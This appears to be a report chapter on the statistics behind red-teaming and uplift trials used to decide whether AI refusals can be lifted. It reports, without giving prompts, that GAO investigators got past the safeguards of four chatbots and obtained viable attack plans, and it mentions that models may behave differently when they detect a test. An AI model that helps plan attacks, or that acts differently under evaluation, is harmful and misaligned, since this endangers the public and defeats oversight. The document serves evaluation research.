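The arithmetic so far has treated the clean record as the main source of evidence. One could object that nobody starts out knowing so little. Doctors know a good deal about contrast agents before the first patient receives a new one, and AI developers know something about biology and about their users.

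The objection is correct, and prior knowledge can make a large difference. Winkler and colleagues redid the contrast agent example for someone who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and was 95 percent sure its risk was below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients with no reaction, that person should be 95 percent sure the risk is below 0.11 percent. The rule of three gave a ceiling of 1.8 percent from the same patients, about sixteen times as high.

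Even someone with no opinion about a probability has to choose how to represent that ignorance. Statisticians have several standard ways to do so, which give similar answers with most kinds of data but different answers when no events have been observed. Depending on the choice, the upper limit for the contrast agent could be anywhere from practically zero to 1.8 percent.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating a cautious ceiling as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three ceiling as the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at about 2 percent. A realistic estimate put it at about 5 percent, so the "conservative" figure understated the danger. With a refusal, using the ceiling would usually overstate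 the danger instead. A developer that uses the ceiling as its harm rate and also applies a high loss ratio counts the same caution twice.

In the invented example, the starting odds reflect prior knowledge. Suppose outside evidence had already brought them from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 50. The developer would then need to cut them only by a further factor of 2, which takes about 0.7/*h* clean trials instead of 3.2/*h*. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 6,900 trials rather than 32,000. At 1 in 10 million, it is still 6.9 million, so for the rarest harms, nearly all of the reduction in the odds would have to come from other evidence.

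Littlewood and Strigini show how much a conclusion about rare failures can depend on what the observer believed before testing. In their example, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one version of the calculation, the observer must have given it a 46 percent chance before the test began, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

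A belief that strong needs a source. In the contrast agent example, it came from long experience with a similar product, in patients whose reactions doctors could see. For software, Littlewood and Strigini found no good measure of how similar two products were, and a short run of past successes gave little support for such a belief. If a company's method has worked on all ten of its past projects, an observer who began with no opinion should still give the eleventh about a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. An AI developer that has blocked a subject in every model it has released has no such projects to learn from.

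## What red-teaming can show about lifting a refusal

A developer can have red-teamers ask dangerous questions instead of waiting to see how the model answers real users. A dangerous answer hurts nobody as long as it stays with the testers, and prompts cost little to run, so they can try thousands before a release. But testers count harmful answers, while the refusal exists to prevent attacks and injuries. Even after a perfect test, the developer must still argue what the count implies about those harms.

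### Testing the model and testing the refusal

To test what a model can do, testers need a copy without the refusal, but to test whether they can defeat the refusal, they need the product that customers use. Developers commission both kinds of work, often from the same people. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers evaluating what the company's models can do in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

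Suppose testers spend a month on a released product and get nothing dangerous out of it. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and the refusal held. If the refusal is a good one, testers would get nothing in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the developer in the invented example still has odds of 1 to 4 that its refusal is necessary. The developer has good evidence that the refusal works, but that isn't a reason to lift it.

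If the testers do get through, the refusal may be preventing less harm than the developer assumed, which gives some support to the view that it might as well be lifted. If half of all would-be attackers already get their answers, lifting the refusal adds only half as much harm, and the loss ratio falls from 100 to 50. The developer would then have to cut its odds by a factor of 12.5 instead of 25, which still takes a lot of evidence. The developer could also fix the weakness rather than lift the refusal. And a professional's success in one day doesn't show how many amateurs would give up after ten minutes.

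A capability test with the refusal turned off gives much more direct evidence about whether to lift it, but the developer still has to know how strong the evidence from a failed attempt is.

### The evidential ceiling

A developer can work this out before running the test. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds, given the number of trials the developer can run. Results that point towards safety have a separate ceiling from results that point towards danger. A decision to lift the refusal depends on the ceiling for safety, and with a fixed list of prompts, only a test that produces no harmful answers can reach it.

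Let *h* now stand for the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer from a harmful model. Kaur compares this with a safe model that has half the rate, because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean test with *n* prompts is then

$$\left(\frac{1-h}{1-h/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-nh/2}$$

Later analysis of red-teaming results, such as combining them into a score or presenting them differently, cannot add information about the model.

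Now suppose the developer can afford at most *N* prompts and has to cut its odds by a factor of *k*. A clean test can do this only if

$$h > \frac{2 \ln k}{N}$$

The boundary rate is the lowest rate of harm at which a clean run of prompts can lower the odds by the required factor. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical maximum, which puts the boundary for halving the odds at about 1 in 72,000. The hypothetical developer needs a factor of 25, so its boundary is about 1 in 15,500. For rarer harms, no practical number of prompts is enough, however varied they are. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, a clean run of 100,000 prompts would move the developer's odds from 1:4 to 1:4.02.

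How strictly graders mark the answers affects which side of the boundary a harm falls on. If they count partial help as harmful, harmful answers become more common, and a test that finds none is stronger evidence that the model is safe. But a safe model will also fail more often.

If developers suspect that a harm is rare enough to fall below the boundary, Kaur advises them to stop building larger sets of prompts, admit that a clean test of practical size cannot establish safety, and name the other evidence they are relying on. Kaur does not claim that weapons information falls below the boundary, since the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

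The table gives Kaur's figures for how many clean, independent prompts are needed. Where the calculation compares a safe rate with a harmful rate, the safe rate is half the harmful rate.

| What a clean test has to achieve | Harmful rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of harm | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a harmful model under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
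| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur calculates the required factor from the loss ratio and the starting odds, using the same rule that gave a factor of 25 for the hypothetical developer. The bottom row shows the factor a developer would need if it started with even odds and a loss ratio of 100.

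### Where a modest test is enough

The first column of the table is good news for developers. Suppose a developer has blocked questions about drug doses because it fears that the model would get 1 in 100 of them dangerously wrong. Without putting anyone at risk of taking a wrong dose, it could turn the refusal off for a test, put about 640 varied questions to the model and have pharmacists mark the answers. If none of the answers was dangerous, the odds of harm would fall by a factor of 25, and the developer could lift the refusal.

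The example is easy because the feared error is common and a pharmacist can recognise it by reading the answer. But an answer about weapons may be correct, and the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

Kaur objects to the growing view that safety tests are close to worthless, and uses the common harms to argue against it. At a harmful rate of 1 in 100, a clean test of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a test with one harmful answer. For rarer harms the order reverses. The two results are equally strong at what Kaur calls the crossing rate, which, when the safe rate is half the harmful one, is

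$$h \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n}$$

For 520 prompts this is about 1 in 750, and for 100,000 prompts about 1 in 144,000. Converting Kaur's figures for 520 prompts into changes in the odds of harm gives:

| Harmful rate | After a clean test | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | divide by 13.7 | divide by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | divide by 3.7 | divide by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | divide by 1.3 | multiply by 1.5 |
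| 1 in 10,000 | divide by 1.03 | multiply by 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | divide by 1.003 | multiply by 2.0 |

The top rows need careful reading. At a rate of 1 in 100, a single harmful answer is evidence of safety, because a harmful model would have given about five and a safe one between two and three. Both results are therefore reassuring, and the clean test is the stronger evidence of safety. Kaur acknowledges this change of direction, but the headline claim sounds more surprising than it is. Clean tests are also rare at this rate, since a safe model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 200 would pass all 520 prompts only about 7 percent of the time.

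In the bottom rows, one harmful answer can at most double the odds that the model is harmful, because a harmful model gives such answers only twice as often as a safe one. A developer might instead ask whether the model can produce the dangerous answer at all. A confirmed example is then very strong evidence. If testing a model that lacks the ability has a 5 percent chance of producing such a finding by mistake, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 20. A clean run of ordinary prompts hardly changes those odds, since a capable model may well not give a rare answer during the run. Kaur warns against comparing the factor of 20 with the figures in the table, because they apply to different questions.

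When a refusal guards against a rare and terrible answer, red-teaming is better at showing that a model can produce that answer than at showing that it can't. One successful afternoon of testing can establish the ability, but months of ordinary prompts may do little to rule it out.

### Eight test suites

Kaur also calculated what eight widely used test suites could establish, given how many prompts each contains. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so the results reflect the size of the tests, not their quality.

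Developers often use these suites to compare two models, but most of the suites are too small for that. If the true rate of harmful answers fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 14.9 percent with XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent with the 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. The chance would be 22.6 percent with AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 18.7 percent with HarmBench, which has 400. An 80 percent chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. If harmful answers were more common, at 8 in 100, half of the suites would be large enough.

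Setting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful outputs is easier. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5 percent chance of passing, meaning that it produces no harmful outputs. But a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass AdvBench 59 percent of the time and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73 percent of the time. Even a suite of 2,100 prompts would miss it 12 percent of the time. By the rule of three, a developer whose model passes AdvBench can say that its rate is probably below about 1 in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that limit instead of announcing that they saw no harmful outputs.

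These calculations overstate how much the suites show, because they treat every prompt as independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to them all in the same way. If a suite's 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

Published results often omit the information readers need to correct for this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that graders judged a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. Counting by prompt, the true rate is probably between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so a customer cannot find out how often the model gives a harmful response.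 In a preliminary look at nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to detect models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. AdvBench consists of prompts that a model ought to refuse, so when an ordinary commercial model passes, the result mainly shows that its refusals worked. A developer considering lifting a refusal would have to run the prompts on an unrestricted copy of the model and have experts judge whether the answers would help an attacker.

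### Why a skilled tester counts as one trial

In most serious red-teaming, an expert chooses each question based on the earlier replies, so a hundred questions make up only one trial. To run a second trial, the developer has to start again with another tester who knows nothing of the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each question as a separate trial.

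One trial of this kind can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts. What matters is how differently the campaign turns out with a harmful model and with a safe one. Suppose a campaign gets a dangerous answer out of a harmful model 90 percent of the time and out of a safe model 10 percent of the time. A campaign that comes back empty-handed has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1} = \frac{1}{9}$$

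The invented developer's odds would fall from 1:4 to 1:36 after one failed campaign and to 1:324 after two. The developer needs 1:100, so two independent campaigns would be enough. Matching one campaign with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts at a harmful rate of 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the same campaign also gets a "dangerous" answer out of a safe model 85 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio becomes

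$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.85} = \frac{2}{3}$$

One failed campaign moves the developer's odds only from 1:4 to 1:6. Reaching 1:100 would take eight such campaigns, and five would shift the odds less than one of the better kind. If the figure were 90 percent for both models, no number of campaigns would change the odds.

This could easily happen in biology. If graders count every alarming paragraph as dangerous, even when the same information is in any library, testers will succeed against almost any competent model. Red-teamers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer. That rate is 90 percent against harmful models in both examples, so a reader who sees only that number cannot tell the useful campaign from the nearly useless one.

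### Checking that the test can find anything

To know how often a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a harmful model, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous capability. They run the same campaign against the control and see whether they find the capability. If they don't, the developer can't conclude anything from their failure to find it in the new model.

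Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Even a reported rate may be imprecise. If testers run ten campaigns against the control and succeed in nine, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55 percent. If the rate for a safe model is 10 percent, one failed campaign would divide the odds by about 2 when the control's true rate is 55 percent, instead of by 9 when it is 90 percent. To measure the control's rate more precisely, the developer has to spend a fair part of its testing budget on a model it already understands.

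A control for weapons knowledge is hard to establish because nobody has proved that a model can help an attacker build a working biological weapon from start to finish. Testers can make a control for a harmless stand-in task, for example by teaching a model the answer, but the usual doubt about whether a stand-in represents the real task then applies to the control too.

The success rate against a safe model is harder still to measure, because measuring it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe. If testers know only an upper bound on this rate, Kaur advises using that bound, which is the cautious choice because it makes a failed campaign count for less.

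The rates of 90, 85 and 10 percent are illustrations and do not come from a published test, so developers should not treat them as measurements. The harm rates in the audit are also assumptions, although Kaur argues that the broad conclusion, that current suites are large enough at 1 in 100 and far too small at 1 in 10,000, holds across the plausible range. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and much of it goes back to the 1983 work on the rule of three. Kaur is the sole author and works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm, but this does not affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check. Kaur leaves open how well adaptive testing copes with very rare harms, and calls this the most important unanswered question for the results.

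### From test prompts to real use

Even a large test that produces no harmful answers puts an upper bound on their rate only for prompts like the ones tested. The developer can apply that bound to real use only by assuming that users ask similar things. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions.

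That isn't necessarily a fault, because the real questions came from ordinary users and the test writers meant to imitate attackers. Whether they succeeded is unknown, since Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A developer with an interim refusal may be better placed than outside researchers, because it can privately run the requests it has blocked on an unrestricted copy of the model and see what the model would have told those users.

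Red-teaming results also depend on who does the testing and what access they have, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks. A clean result from generalists with a week and a public account is weak evidence about what a virologist could do in three months with an unrestricted copy of the model. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a clean result weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

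### Four chatbots and a government watchdog

Like a test that finds nothing, a test that succeeds can be hard to interpret. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, showed this in November 2026. Its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* describes an attempt to get attack plans from four popular chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies.

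In the spring of that year, investigators had randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four reacted, for example by refusing a request or removing information. The investigators got past them each time and, in under 12 hours per chatbot, obtained information on methods and specific targets. Three of the chatbots also suggested when to attack. GAO checked the material through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions flaws in them, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event. GAO withheld the prompts and did not identify which chatbot had produced which plan.

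The investigators tested refusals on products that anyone could use and showed that determined people could defeat them. That is a good reason for the companies to repair their safeguards. But if the investigators had failed to defeat the refusals, nobody could have used that result to argue for lifting one.

The test was also small. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that investigators sent more than 300 prompts to one company's chatbot. By the company's account, about a third drew harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. If the investigators adapted their prompts to the replies, as testers usually do, those prompts count as one campaign and the whole test as four, one for each chatbot. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026),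 GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparing the chatbots.

Anthropic's more important objection was that GAO had not checked what people could find without a chatbot, and so had not measured uplift. In its online summary, GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new" but says that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". That time saving may be real, but it is GAO's judgment, since no group of investigators tried to produce the same plans with an ordinary search engine. GAO replied to Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

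OpenAI asked how much of each plan had come from ChatGPT. Investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience to write the plans. GAO pointed to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

Both objections matter when deciding whether to lift a refusal. The investigators would have obtained their plans whether the chatbots save an attacker months of work or a patient person with a search engine could do as well in the same time, because the chatbots had the information either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the investigators' success barely changes the odds that answering such requests adds harm. It does show that the models can produce the material, which rules out the simplest argument for lifting the refusals, that the models have no such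 material to withhold.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. Google said GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates different accounts differently and that the investigators' paid American accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, so another tester might have faced stricter refusals. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

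OpenAI went furthest, rerunning the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It said the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The model also refused the prompts behind three responses that OpenAI admitted had fallen short of its policies. According to IBTimes UK, nobody outside the company had verified this. The investigators had aimed those requests at an older model, and someone starting with GPT-6 Astra would adjust their requests to its replies. So even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the rerun shows that the old approach no longer works, but not whether a new campaign would find one that does.

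## What uplift studies can show about lifting a refusal

An uplift study adds the comparison that GAO's test lacked. Its organisers recruit people, give some of them a model and the rest only ordinary tools, set everyone the same task and compare the results. They assign people at random because those who choose to use a model may differ in skill or persistence from those who don't. Participants do a substitute for the harmful task, which might be writing a plan that nobody will carry out or growing a harmless virus.

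Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard way to run such studies. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people without the model score zero, the ratio is infinite, which is the framework's most serious warning. Vaccaro and colleagues also want the model to attempt the task alone, to show whether people are contributing anything or just passing on its answers.

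Like a capability test, an uplift study has to be run with the refusal off, or it may only measure how well the refusal works. Even then, the usual comparison, between an unrestricted model and the internet, can overstate what lifting the refusal would add, because some people already get round it. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with the internet, 7 percent with the model that customers use and 12 percent with an unrestricted copy. The study would find a rise of 7 percentage points, but lifting the refusal would add only 5.

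### The first trials

RAND and OpenAI published early trials in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The plans did not differ significantly in viability. Vaccaro and colleagues put the uplift ratio at 0.94, with only four to six teams in each condition. OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, 25 in each condition, who worked on research tasks related to creating a biological threat. The uplift ratio was 1.15, which was also not significant.

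In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists a significant ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, and ratios that were not significant for Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (1.5). Anthropic's earlier report on Sonnet 3.7 gave a significant ratio of 2.1 for the same kind of plan. The gap between the two results for Sonnet 3.7 is larger than the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 in the 2025 trial, so the ratio in one trial is a poor guide to the ratio in another.

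The review lists each trial's task, design, sample size and results, but not whether refusals were off. Anyone using these trials to help decide whether to lift a refusal has to check that first.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

These trials all tested what people could write, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what they could do at a laboratory bench. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, learning the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They made adeno-associated virus, which biologists commonly use to carry genes into cells and which is not known to cause disease.

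The study comprised 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. They also provided an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant. Everyone had four hours' training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Four of its members later reported using some anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

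The models ran without safety classifiers. Any refusals that developers had trained into the models remained, but growing cells and copying DNA are routine in biology, so those refusals probably interfered very little.

The main test was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

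Other results looked better for the models. In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all five of the trial's tasks, they estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

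The participants' chats help explain the weak effect. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the study's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Forty percent of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

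### Why "no significant difference" is not clearance

Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models would finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 73 percent chance of detecting a model that tripled a novice's odds of success, and a 36 percent chance of detecting one that doubled them.

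Consider what this means for the invented developer, which starts with odds of 1 to 4 that its refusal is necessary and must get them down to 1 to 100. Suppose that lifting is harmful if the model triples a novice's odds of success, and safe if it has no effect. A test at the usual 5 percent level finds no significant difference about 95 percent of the time if lifting is safe, and 27 percent of the time if it is harmful. The likelihood ratio is

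$$\frac{0.27}{0.95} \approx 0.28$$

The developer's odds fall from 1:4 to about 1:14. If a doubling would already be harmful, they fall only to 1:6.

The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence than knowing only that the result was "not significant", because slightly fewer people finished with models than without. Based on how well each assumption fits the counts, the odds of a tripling fall by a factor of about 6 and the odds of a doubling by about 2.4, both far short of the factor of 25 that the developer needs.

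A finding of "no significant difference" would by itself divide the odds by 25 only if the trial's power, its chance of detecting the harmful effect, were about 96 percent. Researchers in many fields accept a power of 80 percent, at which the same finding would divide the odds by less than 5. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95 percent for uplift studies, since missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

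When a result is not significant, they recommend equivalence testing, which checks it against a margin set in advance, as in the contrast agent example. If a share *p* of people succeed in both groups and the largest acceptable rise is *d*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842. With 5 percent success in both groups, as in the laboratory trial, ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points takes

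$$\frac{6.18 \times 0.095}{0.05^2} \approx 235$$

people per group. The numbers grow quickly as the acceptable rise shrinks:

| Rise to rule out, from 5% success | People per group at 80% power | People per group at 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 59 | 103 |
| 5 points | 235 | 411 |
| 2 points | 1,470 | 2,570 |
| 1 point | 5,900 | 10,300 |

A trial with about 77 people per group can rule out a rise of about 9 percentage points in the success rate, but it could still miss a model that nearly tripled that rate. Ruling out a rise of 1 point under the same conditions would take about 11,800 people and 1.8 million hours of laboratory time.

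A study can get a more precise answer without recruiting more people by measuring something more common than complete success, such as how many steps participants finish. But a novice who gets halfway to making a virus has not made one, so the developer then has to argue what partial progress implies about the risk of harm.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for uplift studies. It favored describing in detail how AI changes what people do, partly because nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a single go or no-go decision. Lifting a refusal is such a decision, however. A description can show why a model failed to help, and therefore what might change with a better one, but the developer still needs to know how large an effect the study could have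 missed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, asks developers to state this plainly, especially for small trials.

### Newer trials

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift with models of about the same age. Its 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to over 17 percent with models. The headline figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer, while accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high. Only part of the study was randomized, because the ten people who did most of the written tests alternated between conditions by a fixed rule.

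The safeguards were on, and 89.6 percent of participants using models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some of them may never have been refused. The study is good evidence that the safeguards did not prevent uplift on these problems, but it can't show how much better participants would have done without them.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On one virology test, Hindustan Times reports, experts scored 22 percent on average, novices with models scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. But in the laboratory, models barely changed how many novices finished. Answering questions about an experiment is evidently different from making it work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work.

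Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran one of the largest trials, in which 527 participants without specialist expertise planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The first three scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties, while the nuclear scenario involved smuggling material. Some participants planned with a model, some planned without one, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

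The researchers had set three conditions for material uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, amount to at least 10 percent of the grading scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met all three.

This rule prevents false alarms well, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and failing to meet a demanding standard of danger does not establish safety. To justify lifting a refusal on biology, Amazon would have to show that any improvement in the biological plans was below an acceptable limit.

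Amazon first tested a pre-release version of the model, before adding protections against the radiological uplift. The company then trained the model further, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Like red-teaming that fails to defeat a refusal, the second result is a reason to keep the protections rather than lift them.

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a much smaller trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people with no science background had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

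Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial cannot support this. Every participant had a model, so there was no group without one for comparison. And with one Beam user in ten scoring above zero, the true share of such novices who would do so could plausibly range from under 1 percent to almost 40 percent.

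The comparison was useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether Beam gave more help than a model people could already use. Refusals may complicate even that, because on a separate test Beam refused 64.6 percent of high-risk biology requests, while most of the other models refused 35.9 percent or fewer. If the version in the trial refused as readily, its users may have scored lower because it withheld answers, and anyone who removed the refusals might get more help than those users did. Reflection said it treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several and was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

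### Stand-in tasks and stand-in attackers

A larger trial can reduce statistical uncertainty, but it cannot show what would happen in a real attack. Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate whether each plan would work, because nobody could ethically carry one out. They call this artificiality irreducible in such research. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and tested the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. For the Beam trial, the experts left several key steps out of the grading scheme in case the scheme became a source of dangerous information.

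Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to choose better stand-in tasks. Researchers would score each task on features such as its complexity, the expertise it requires and its time horizon, then calculate how similar the stand-in is to the task of concern. They would test the method on pairs of tasks that people can safely perform, to learn how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

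The idea is sensible, but the details are still rough. In the main text, a stand-in should explain at least 25 percent of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6 percent. In the appendix's worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a stand-in an 88 percent chance of being valid. The same formula and numbers would give a stand-in with no similarity a 68 percent chance. The numbers are only illustrations, and the paper says that researchers must replace them with measured ones. Even then, researchers would have to assume that the pattern continues from safe tasks to a weapon.

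Participants differ from attackers too. In the laboratory trial, they could not study the tasks outside their sessions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most of those doing written tasks were hourly staff who earned nothing extra for good answers. An attacker might work every night for a year. This difference could bias the results either way, because a determined person might get more out of a model but might also succeed without one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives can dramatically change how people perform, and that members of a comparison group may use AI after hours or encounter it in ordinary search results. Such exposure would make the model look less useful than it is.

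Most trials also focus on novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone attacker mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can combine that information with skills and equipment it already has. Well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement could do more harm in their hands. A trial that found a model safe for novices would therefore not show whether it was safe to answer everyone.

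### How much uplift is acceptable

Even if a trial overcame all these problems and produced a precise answer, the developer would still need a limit to compare it with, and there is no agreed one. Anthropic used a ratio of 2.8 for written plans. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and Gupta and colleagues use a tenth of the grading scale.

The choice of acceptable ratio can decide whether a study passes. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate had an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial would pass if the acceptable ratio were 5 and fail if it were 2. It would also narrowly pass at 2.8, but Anthropic chose that figure for scores on written plans, and there's no reason to think the same ratio is acceptable for success in the laboratory.

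Ratios also hide how often people succeed. A model that raises the chance of success from 1 in a million to 5 in a million has the same ratio as one that raises it from 10 percent to 50 percent. The expected number of extra successful attacks depends on the difference between the two rates and on how many people try. If 1,000 people tried, the first model would add 0.004 successful attacks and the second would add 400.

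A high loss ratio calls for a low limit, and halving the limit quadruples the number of participants a trial needs. A convincing trial therefore needs the most participants for the refusals that people are most afraid to lift.

### When the tested model is out of date

The laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025, and its results appeared on 18 February 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead among frontier models changes hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would have changed about five times between the start of the trial and the publication of its results. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the laboratory work, and the organisers added both to the trial.

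If an uplift study finds that a model gives novices substantial help, a more capable successor will probably give them at least as much, unless its developer has deliberately removed the relevant knowledge or people can now get the same help elsewhere. But a finding that a model is safe usually doesn't carry over to its successor, which may be able to give help that the tested model couldn't.

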